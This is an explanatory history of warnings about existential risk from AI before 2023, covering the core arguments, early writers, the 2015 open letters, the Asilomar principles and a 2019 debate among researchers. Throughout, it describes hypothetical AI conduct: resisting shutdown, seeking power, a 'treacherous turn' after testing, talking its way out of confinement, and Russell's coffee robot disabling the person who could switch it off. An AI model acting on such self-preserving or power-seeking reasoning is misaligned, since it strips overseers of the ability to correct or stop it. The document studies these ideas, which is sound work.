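# Warnings of Existential Risk from AI Before 2023: Who Made Them, What They Said and How They Were Received

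## The argument in outline and its history to 2013

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists had discussed it for about seventy years before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and brought AI to wide public attention. Most had misaligned AI in mind, meaning systems that pursue aims their designers or users did not intend. "Alignment" refers both to the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend and to the research field that works on it.

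The definition of existential risk comes from the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined an existential disaster as any event that ends Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential (Bostrom 2009). A future in which people survive but have no prospect of ever again deciding anything important would therefore count.

### The core argument

Writers put the case differently, but most versions run through the same five steps:

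1. People build AI systems that match or exceed human ability across most of the tasks that matter.
2. The goals of those systems are not quite the goals their designers intended.
3. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to avoid shutdown and to gain resources.
4. A capable enough system could succeed at both, even against human opposition.
5. People never recover control, so the loss is permanent.

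The list does not include malice or consciousness. Because the probabilities of the steps multiply, modest disagreements about each step become large ones about the conclusion. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets about 33 per cent for the whole chain, while someone who gives each step 50 per cent gets about 3 per cent. Muehlhauser (2012), in a chapter written with Anna Salamon, avoided detailed stories about the future for this reason and defended three broad claims instead: a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow, and the possibility that an uncontrolled transition would destroy everything people value.

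Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, if intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. It answers the objection that a machine clever enough to outwit people would also see that harming them is wrong. His example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. As Burden (2023) retells it in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, the machine works out that it can make more of them by turning the Earth, inhabitants included, into a paperclip factory. It might understand human ethics and still have no reason to act on it. Capping the order at one million paperclips does not obviously help, since the machine can never be quite certain of its count and can always use more of the planet for checking. The thesis is only about what is possible, and it leaves open how often real engineering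 would produce such goals.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means. For example, a system built to find a cure for malaria and one built to win at chess would both fail if someone switched them off, and both would do better with more computing power. Researchers call the resulting behaviour power-seeking when a system gains or keeps influence that its designers did not intend it to have.

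Burden describes a later result by Nate Soares and colleagues about the obvious remedy, an off switch. If the designers assign too low a value to the outcome in which a person presses the button, the system has a reason to resist. If they assign too high a value, it has a reason to provoke its overseers into pressing the button. If they value being pressed and not being pressed exactly equally, it has a reason to take wild gambles and force a shutdown whenever a gamble goes badly.

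All of this assumes that an AI system chooses whatever action best serves a fixed goal. Burden points out that people, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave that way, and that nobody knows whether a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field) would have to. In 2019, prominent AI researchers were still arguing in public about whether instrumental convergence applies to the machines people actually build.

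Misalignment differs from misuse, in which the system does what its user wants and the user wants something terrible, such as a new pathogen. It also differs from the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and intrusive surveillance, which are the main concern of the AI ethics research community. These categories overlap somewhat, since a hiring program that marks down women is also, in a sense, pursuing an aim its designers did not intend. The existential argument adds a system capable enough to prevent people from correcting it and a loss that nobody can repair.

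### Turing, Wiener and Good

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, starts in 1863 with the English writer Samuel Butler, who predicted that machines would come to hold supremacy over the world and urged people to destroy every one of them. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took up Butler's theme in two talks in 1951. In a BBC broadcast that May, he called the danger that machines might surpass people "remote but not astronomically remote" and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium. He said people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but would still feel greatly humbled. In the other talk, he said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

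It is hard to know how seriously Turing meant these passages. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers in 2004, dismissed them as comic-strip stuff, while other scholars have read them as satire with a serious point. Turing did not explain why the machines' aims would conflict with people's.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1949 he wrote that every degree of independence given to a machine is a degree of possible defiance. The essay went unpublished at the time, as Markoff later recounted in the New York Times, but Vice has since reprinted the passage. Wiener (1960) made the argument more fully in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*. He began with a program that played checkers (draughts) and learned from its own games.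 After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that machines could go beyond their designers, and that because they worked so much faster than people, human criticism might come long after it was any use.

In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped. In another, a machine trained on war games wins on points but sacrifices the nation's survival, because the rules of the game did not capture what the country wanted. Wiener concluded that when people cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This is essentially what is now called the alignment problem. He also doubted that a servant could be both perfectly obedient and perfectly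 intelligent, and compared the difficulty to that of a Roman master with a cleverer Greek slave.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who wrote a well-known checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. He wrote that "A machine is not a genie", according to the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules. The reply is less damaging than it sounds, because Wiener's bottle factory does exactly what its programmer specified, and the specification is the problem. Samuel's "subsidiary" intentions are also close to what later writers meant by instrumental goals. Samuel (1981) still disagreed with Wiener, writing in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* that he had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation"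 and that events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified.

The press, at least, noticed Wiener. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper clipping headed "Machines That Think Held Evil". In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he agreed that computers might get the upper hand and blamed intellectual laziness about what people can safely leave to them. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a *Fortune* feature, opened with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster. But according to *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004), the larger argument of the decade was about unemployment, the loss of human autonomy to technical systems, and nuclear weapons. Few others made Wiener's narrower point about specifying purposes.

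The British statistician I. J. Good, who broke German codes with Turing during the war, supplied the idea of runaway improvement. In a 1959 report for IBM, he wrote that machines able to design better machines would lead either to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. He was more optimistic in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

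Good's best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), began with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that people who quote the passage often leave out this condition. The omission makes Good read as a pure optimist, when his optimism depends, oddly, on the machine itself telling people how to control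 it.

Good saw some of the difficulty himself. In a 1970 passage that Muehlhauser reprints, he explained that being ready to cut the power might not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He asked for an association to study the matter and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. The chronologies list nothing of the kind before 2000. Late in life he changed his mind about the paper's opening sentence. Barrat found a biographical note that Good had written for a 1998 award ceremony, but that nobody read aloud. In it, Good suspected that "survival" should have been "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

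### From Vinge to Bostrom

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought Good had not followed his own idea far enough. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He used "singularity" to mean the point beyond which existing models of the future stop working. He listed human extinction among the possible results.

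Vinge argued against two proposed safeguards, confinement and built-in rules. He thought confinement would fail because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would eventually think of some helpful-looking advice that set it free. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. He thought competition would also defeat any ban, since a law against such machines would only ensure that someone else built them first. Others drew a different conclusion from the same pressures. The roboticist Hans Moravec granted in 1988 that intelligent machines threatened human existence, but he recommended continuing anyway because a stagnant culture would eventually fall to a virus or an asteroid.

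Scientists who took any notice were unimpressed. In *Our Final Century*, a book about threats to civilisation, the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe", and compared belief in the singularity to the Christian expectation of the Rapture. Pairing them is a little unfair to Vinge, since Kurzweil expected the singularity in 2045 and looked forward to it. Burden still finds the scepticism reasonable, because the claims were grand and had no formal framework or observations to support them. Rees took technological risk seriously, so his dismissal is some evidence of how the subject was regarded at the time.

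Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. Until 2006 its stated mission, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky believed at the time that a superintelligence would be controllable if its makers got its goals right, and he proposed that it should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Over the decade the institute turned from building advanced AI to preventing a catastrophe from it, an aim that *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, states outright. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky also ran a rough test of Vinge's point about confinement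 by playing a boxed AI in conversation with a human gatekeeper. He persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in the three games that Timelines Wiki lists between 2002 and 2005, though a person persuading volunteers is weak evidence about machines.

Steve Omohundro and Bostrom supplied the remaining steps of the core argument, which was complete in print by 2012. Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that goal-seeking systems, whatever their goals, would tend to preserve themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and resist changes to their goals. Bostrom had published the paperclip example in 2003. In 2012 he generalised Omohundro's drives into instrumental convergence and presented it alongside the orthogonality thesis.

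Few people outside a small circle were reading this work. The field got most of its early funding from two technology investors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, and had close ties to transhumanism, the movement to enhance humans through technology. Those associations probably made the field easier for academics to ignore. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument a much wider audience in 2014.

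### Kinds of evidence

From 2014 the record grows, and it consists of four sorts of material that support different conclusions.

An open letter shows that its signers endorsed a particular text on a particular date, but it is poor evidence of how worried any of them was. Drafters tend to soften the wording until enough people will sign, and two signers may care about different sentences. A missing signature is even weaker evidence, since the person may never have seen the letter.

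Individual statements in books, essays and interviews are better for finding out what someone thought and why. They can also record a change of mind, as Good's note of 1998 does. They cannot show how common a view was, because people with strong opinions write more about the subject than people with none.

Giving a probability requires a speaker to be specific, and it lets readers compare people who all say they are "concerned". The comparison is valid only if the estimates refer to the same event over the same period, and often they do not. Some are for extinction and others for existential catastrophe, which is broader, and some cover this century while others cover all time. The estimates are also degrees of belief, since there is no series of past cases from which to calculate them. An expert can give a figure and be badly wrong, as Good was with 1978.

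Only surveys can show how opinion was distributed across a whole field, and they can do so only if the people who answered resemble those who did not. Small changes in a question can also change the answers substantially. Even a perfect survey would measure what researchers believed about a technology that did not yet exist, and researchers who were skilled at building AI systems were not necessarily good at forecasting what those systems would do.

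## 2014 to 2017: the first open letters and who signed them

In the spring of 2014, four scientists used the film *Transcendence*, in which a dying scientist uploads his mind to a computer, as an occasion to write about AI for a general audience. The Independent put Stephen Hawking's name in the headline, but he wrote the article with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and two MIT physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They argued that its effects depended in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They thought the world was treating AI more or less as if aliens had announced that they would arrive in a few decades and people had replied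 only that they would leave the lights on. They gave no probability or date. They saw little serious research outside four non-profit institutes, including the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had just helped to found.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed that summer. Much of its core argument was already in print, but the book added reasons why the obvious precautions might fail. For example, a system too weak to resist its makers has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, because they would otherwise switch it off. Good behaviour during testing is therefore weak evidence of what the system will do once it can resist. Bostrom called a change in behaviour at that point a "treacherous turn". He also described how harmless-sounding goals can go wrong. A machine meant to make people smile, for instance, might do it by paralysing their facial muscles. In *Artificial intelligence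 and existential risk*, a survey of British press coverage, Nerlich (2023) highlights a passage from the book, quoted in The Guardian, that compares people facing an intelligence explosion to small children playing with a bomb.

Bill Gates recommended Bostrom's book, and so did Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX. In August 2014 Musk tweeted that it was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He also called AI humanity's biggest existential threat and compared developing it to "summoning the demon". Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, credits the book with an outsize effect on the debate and adds that some would call it fear-mongering. By November 2015 Bostrom was prominent enough for a long New Yorker profile, Khatchadourian's *The Doomsday Invention* (2015).

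Some people in the field thought the press had misunderstood them. Two of them replied in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (December 2014). They did not expect human-level AI within two decades, and their forecasts were later than those of most AI scientists. But they wanted to start safety research early because they thought it would itself take decades. They feared that a machine would wipe out humanity as a side effect, not that it would "wake up" and want to kill everyone.

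### The letter of January 2015

From 2 to 5 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept journalists out so that people could talk candidly. The planning committee included the three founders of DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought the year before, and research directors from Google and Microsoft. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had funded much of the earlier work, helped pay for the conference. Three of the four themes were the economy, the law, and how and when human-level AI might arrive. The fourth, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", had Bostrom and Musk among its speakers and Vinge and Yudkowsky on its panel.

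Russell drafted an open letter and was the first to sign it, according to Slashdot's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*. A participant's note at the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) records that the letter circulated at the conference. The institute announced the letter on 11 January.

The letter, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and mild. The signers observe that AI is progressing steadily and that an end to disease and poverty is "not unfathomable". They recommend research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", by which they mean that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not contain the words "extinction", "existential", "superintelligence" or "risk". Its strongest word of warning is "pitfalls", and a researcher who cared only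 about the reliability of self-driving cars could have signed it without hesitation.

The stronger material was in an attached research document. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark later published it as an article, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Its first half covers near-term subjects such as unemployment, liability for car crashes, autonomous weapons and privacy. The second half concerns AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. They argue that a modest investment in this work is justified if the chance of building such AI is non-negligible, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. As a warning against confident dismissal, they cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But forecasters have also predicted advances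 too early, as Good did when he guessed 1978.

In the pages on long-term control, Russell and colleagues restated instrumental convergence in engineering language. They called a system "corrigible" if it would not resist being switched off, repurposed or substantially altered, and proposed research into designing one. They were more tentative about resource acquisition. They asked under what conditions it is the best strategy, and suggested studying goals of limited scope, systems that give little weight to the distant future, and simple programs that show the behaviour on a small scale.

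On the intelligence explosion, they quoted a 2008–09 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. The panel had reported "overall skepticism" about the idea but thought more research on it worthwhile. They came closest to mentioning extinction when they quoted a recently announced Stanford study, which asked whether superintelligences might escape control and "threaten humanity". They "vigorously" contested some people's description of the research agenda as "anti-AI".

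Few headlines reflected this caution. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* described the letter fairly, though one subheading referred to AI "developing beyond human control". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* praised the CIO article as one of unfortunately few serious reviews. The coverage became more excited on 15 January, when Musk gave the institute 10 million dollars for research grants. He said in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) that he did so because leading AI researchers were saying AI safety was important and he agreed. The Christian Science Monitor's headline was *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*, and one in Engadget's *Future of Life Institute* archive referred to keeping AI "from going full Skynet", after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator*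 films.

Journalists had some reason to write about catastrophe. The institute described its mission as reducing existential risks, and Musk had been comparing AI to demons and nuclear weapons for months. But in their headlines, journalists attributed his views to thousands of people who had signed a much weaker statement.

The money went to fairly ordinary research. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, or CSER (2015), announced that most of it would pay for technical work and the rest for economics, law, ethics and policy. About 300 research groups had applied by the end of March. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, the institute chose 37 projects, including a 136,000-dollar study of how to keep AI weapons under meaningful human control. A further 1.5 million dollars went towards a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge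 would run, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, also contributed money.

### Who signed, and how many

The best-known names fall into five groups:

| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Academic AI researchers | Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Tom Dietterich (Oregon State, then president of AAAI), Bart Selman (Cornell), Francesca Rossi (Padova), Yoshua Bengio (Montréal), Geoffrey Hinton (Toronto and Google), Toby Walsh (New South Wales) |
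| Researchers and directors at industrial and non-profit laboratories | Yann LeCun (Facebook), Peter Norvig and Ilya Sutskever (Google), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), Guruduth Banavar (IBM), Oren Etzioni (Allen Institute for AI) |
| Company founders | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman (DeepMind), Elon Musk (SpaceX), Steve Wozniak (Apple), Jaan Tallinn (Skype) |
| Safety researchers | Nick Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Toby Ord (Oxford), Eliezer Yudkowsky, Luke Muehlhauser and Nate Soares (MIRI), Paul Christiano (then a graduate student at Berkeley) |
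| Scientists from other fields | Stephen Hawking, Martin Rees, Frank Wilczek, Max Tegmark |

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, all signed the letter. Their names are on the institute's current page and in the version *AI Magazine* printed in winter 2015, also titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The magazine's editor listed the earliest signatories in the order they signed, and the three are in places 11 to 13.

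The people who signed the letter did not necessarily agree about existential risk. LeCun had been at a dinner in November 2014 at which the Facebook side tried to talk Musk out of his fears, and he signed less than two months later. Etzioni, who signed 15th, became one of the most persistent public critics of those fears. Hinton and Bengio became much more alarmed only years later. Rees had once put Vinge at the edge of the visionary fringe, but both men signed.

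The letter stayed open for signing, so the signature count varies by date. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) listed over 70 on 11 January. CIO reported more than 1,000 within the week, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots more than 4,000 by 18 January. *AI Magazine* gave nearly 7,000 at press time. The institute's page now shows 11,251 at the top, but an older sentence further down gives "over 8,000".

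The same page gives the publication date as 28 October 2015, more than nine months too late. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), the Future of Life Institute's own announcement, gives the correct date of 11 January. *AI Magazine* noted that the signers included artists, filmmakers and health-care workers, so the total is not a count of experts. The institute checks signatures by email and filters out spam and duplicates, but these checks are meant to establish that signers are real, not that they know about AI.

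### The weapons letter and the Luddite Award

On 28 July 2015 Russell and Walsh presented a different letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. It called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The signers feared that such weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists, dictators and warlords. Their warning was about misuse, and the letter contains nothing about superintelligence or human extinction. Hawking, Musk and several others signed both letters.

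This letter attracted more signatures than the first. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 others had signed within about a day. A later copy from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists 20,171 signatures, 2,981 from researchers and 17,190 from others, so only about one signer in seven worked in the field. The current total is 34,378, on a page that is again misdated, this time to February 2016.

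The press often confused the two letters, and a mock prize made the confusion worse. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gives an annual "Luddite Award" for the worst anti-technology idea of the year. In December 2015 ITIF (2015) published ten nominees, listing "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse separately from advocates of a ban on killer robots. Blum, in *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future*, nevertheless traced the "alarmists" entry to the July letter on weapons. When the alarmists won, Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, wrongly reported in The Independent that the weapons letter had warned of a superintelligence turning on its creators and ending humanity. Even Nerlich's 2023 retrospective dates the weapons letter to the start of 2015, when the other letter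 appeared.

The alarmists won with 27 per cent of an online vote open to anyone, which is poor evidence of what the public thought. Robert Atkinson, the think tank's president, granted in the ITIF (2016) announcement that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, and that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk did. His complaint was that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" would frighten politicians and the public into supporting less research. That prediction fared badly, since investment in AI rose steeply in the years that followed. Musk had just helped to found OpenAI, a laboratory that meant to build superintelligence with safeguards. If the warnings affected investment at all, they may have increased it.

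### Objections from AI researchers

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most widely repeated objection in 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said people might be dying of pollution there hundreds of years from now, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet. Elsewhere he made the same comparison about "evil superintelligence".

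Ng saw no path from current software to machines that are conscious or "turn evil". Bostrom and Russell could agree with him completely, because their argument requires neither consciousness nor malice. He also objected that human-level AI would need very different algorithms, so safety work done at the time would be wasted. He pointed out that translation systems had been trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people. This second objection was harder to answer in 2015, because nobody knew what advanced systems would look like. The research document partly answered it by proposing problems that people could already study in simple systems. Ng thought job losses were a bigger worry.

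A related complaint was that the people warning about AI did not build it. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* responded with a list of AI researchers, beginning with Russell, who had made strong statements about extreme risk or had called the subject important. The list disproves the claim that no expert was worried, but it cannot show what share of experts were.

According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent a one-question poll on Etzioni's behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, a group of senior researchers. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never. That September, Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review under a headline stating that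 the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

Russell had answered the poll himself, with "more than 25 years", and was annoyed to be counted among the unworried. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the same magazine, he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity. His results would equally have supported the headline that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Bostrom had never claimed that superintelligence was close, and had written that his argument did not depend on an imminent breakthrough. They added that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore climate change.

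They were right about the poll, which measured expected dates and nothing else. Their own figure needs some care too. Bostrom had surveyed the hundred most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out either "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Only the second of these is an existential catastrophe, so the figure cannot show how many respondents feared one. (A larger survey of machine-learning researchers asked about extremely bad outcomes separately that same year.)

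Etzioni replied in November and apologised only for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and thought that a White House report had eased the problem somewhat. That report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Obama administration published in October 2016, concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy, because the sensible near-term steps were almost the same whether or not the worries were justified. It recommended dealing with existing safety, security and privacy problems while also funding research on longer-term ones. Most of the report was about other subjects, such as jobs, fairness and regulation.

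### The Asilomar Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second private conference, at the Asilomar Hotel in California, where geneticists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of their own work. Hassabis, LeCun, Bostrom, Etzioni and Musk attended. The conference produced a list of 23 principles. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers began with a long list of proposals from existing reports and revised it after surveying the participants. They then had small groups rewrite it at the meeting, and kept only the principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported.

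Unlike the 2015 letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) mention existential risk. Principle 21 requires that the risks AI systems pose, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", be met with planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Principle 22 requires strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves, and principle 23 would allow superintelligence only "for the benefit of all humanity". Most of the principles cover other matters, such as privacy, shared prosperity, and an arms race in autonomous weapons.

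The phrase "expected impact" probably helped the clause pass. Expected impact is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a participant who thought the probability was close to zero could support principle 21 and still conclude that very little needed doing. Principle 19 was similarly flexible. It states that, since there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI.

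The signers' comments show how much they still disagreed. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted principle 19 because a scientist should not make unjustified assumptions, but said it bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI might come very soon. He was much more worried about job losses, or about a terrorist using AI to kill people, than about an AI system deciding to kill people by itself. Bengio named irresponsible or malicious use as one of the greatest dangers. Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher at the University of Louisville, wanted people to prepare for the most capable AI possible, as cryptographers prepare for the strongest attacker.

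The other signers the institute interviewed included academics such as Walsh and Anca Dragan of Berkeley, and researchers from IBM. According to the page's text, 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others signed, a much higher share of specialists than for the weapons letter, but the total at the top of the page is 5,720. The page is dated 11 August 2017, about seven months after the conference.

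### Musk and Zuckerberg

Musk's own warnings were less carefully worded. At Asilomar he said the world was heading for "either superintelligence or civilization ending". In July 2017 he urged American state governors to regulate AI before it was too late, calling it a "fundamental existential risk" for human civilisation, as quoted in KUOW's *Here's a more optimistic view*. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, told Wired on 17 July that many of his colleagues had tried to educate Musk. *The Fearless Side of the Great Debate* (2017), a blog post, presents this as siding with Mark Zuckerberg, although Domingos spoke about a week before Musk and Zuckerberg quarrelled.

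Later that month Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, said in a live video that he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called such talk "pretty irresponsible". He feared that panic would delay real benefits such as safer cars and better diagnosis. Musk replied on Twitter that he had discussed the matter with Zuckerberg, whose "understanding of the subject is limited". Neither man offered any new argument. Their quarrel made it easy to see the question as a clash between two billionaires, although the people on each side disagreed about several different things, including how soon advanced AI would come and whether anyone could usefully prepare for it.

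As late as March 2018, at a conference that Amazon hosted in Palm Springs, Etzioni said that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the case for worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument". Yet by then both DeepMind and OpenAI had groups researching AI safety. Hassabis, who ran DeepMind and had signed the 2015 letter, told Metz that he found both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme. He thought the danger had not yet arrived and that researchers should use the time to prepare for it.

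## 2019: the debate between LeCun, Russell and Bengio

The fullest public argument between leading AI researchers before 2023 took place in the comments under a Facebook post. On 26 September 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, published a short opinion piece, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, on Scientific American's blog network. LeCun posted a link to it on Facebook, and Russell, Bengio, Francesca Rossi and several others replied. LeCun, Russell, Bengio and Rossi had all signed the open letter of January 2015. Ben Pace copied the comments, with light edits, onto a forum for alignment researchers as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

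### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

Zador and LeCun argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. They described intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and said that it does not supply the goal. In animals, natural selection supplied the goals of surviving and reproducing as instincts. Human ancestors were often violent primates who used their intelligence to gain social rank, so people tend to assume that intelligence always comes with a wish to dominate.

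Some other intelligent animals show little drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and female orangutans do not seek dominance. Males of both species sometimes fight over mates, so Zador and LeCun suggested that the drive to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They argued that AI systems have no survival instinct because they never went through natural selection, and so will serve whatever goals people give them.

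This argument is a good answer to films in which a machine wakes up and decides it wants to live, but a weaker one to Bostrom or Omohundro. The fact that evolution can produce a drive to survive doesn't show that nothing else can. The premise that intelligence will serve any goal is also very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which people worried about AI use to argue the opposite.

In the rest of the article, Zador and LeCun ranked several other risks above an accidental takeover, but gave no probability for any of them. They expected armies to use AI as a weapon, and cited a prediction that it might eventually displace 47 per cent of American jobs. They also worried about inequality and about risks nobody had yet thought of.

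### The coffee robot

The first commenter, Elliot Olds, told LeCun that he had never addressed instrumental convergence, the argument that people worried about AI actually make. Russell then gave the argument in its simplest form, using the example of a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee.

His example is a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves from state to state, chooses an action in each and collects rewards. Say the robot gets a reward of 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it does not. On the way it passes a person who has a 1 per cent chance of switching it off. The robot also has a button that "switches off" the person. If it leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. If it presses the button, nobody can stop it, so its expected reward is 1. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore presses the button. The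 gain equals the probability of being switched off, so it is positive however small that probability is.

Russell's point was that nobody had to give the robot hatred, ambition or a survival instinct. He called it a simple mathematical observation, and for the problem he defined, it is. But the result depends on the button costing nothing to press. With invented but plausible costs, the robot's choice changes:

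| Version of the problem | Leave the person alone | Press the button | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's original | 0.99 | 1.00 | Press |
| Pressing carries a 3 per cent chance that other people stop the robot | 0.99 | 0.97 | Leave alone |
| Pressing causes a delay, and late coffee is worth 5 per cent less | 0.99 | 0.95 | Leave alone |
| The designers subtract 10 points for pressing | 0.99 | −9.00 | Leave alone |

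The robot presses the button only when the penalty for pressing is smaller than the risk that pressing removes. Most of the argument on Facebook was about how large that penalty would be in practice and who would make sure it was large enough.

Russell had sometimes put the claim too strongly. LeCun quoted an earlier Vanity Fair interview in which Russell said that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself, and that LeCun's denial was "simply and mathematically false". A machine whose goal is to be switched off is an obvious exception. LeCun also complained, with some justification, that Russell had effectively called him stupid.

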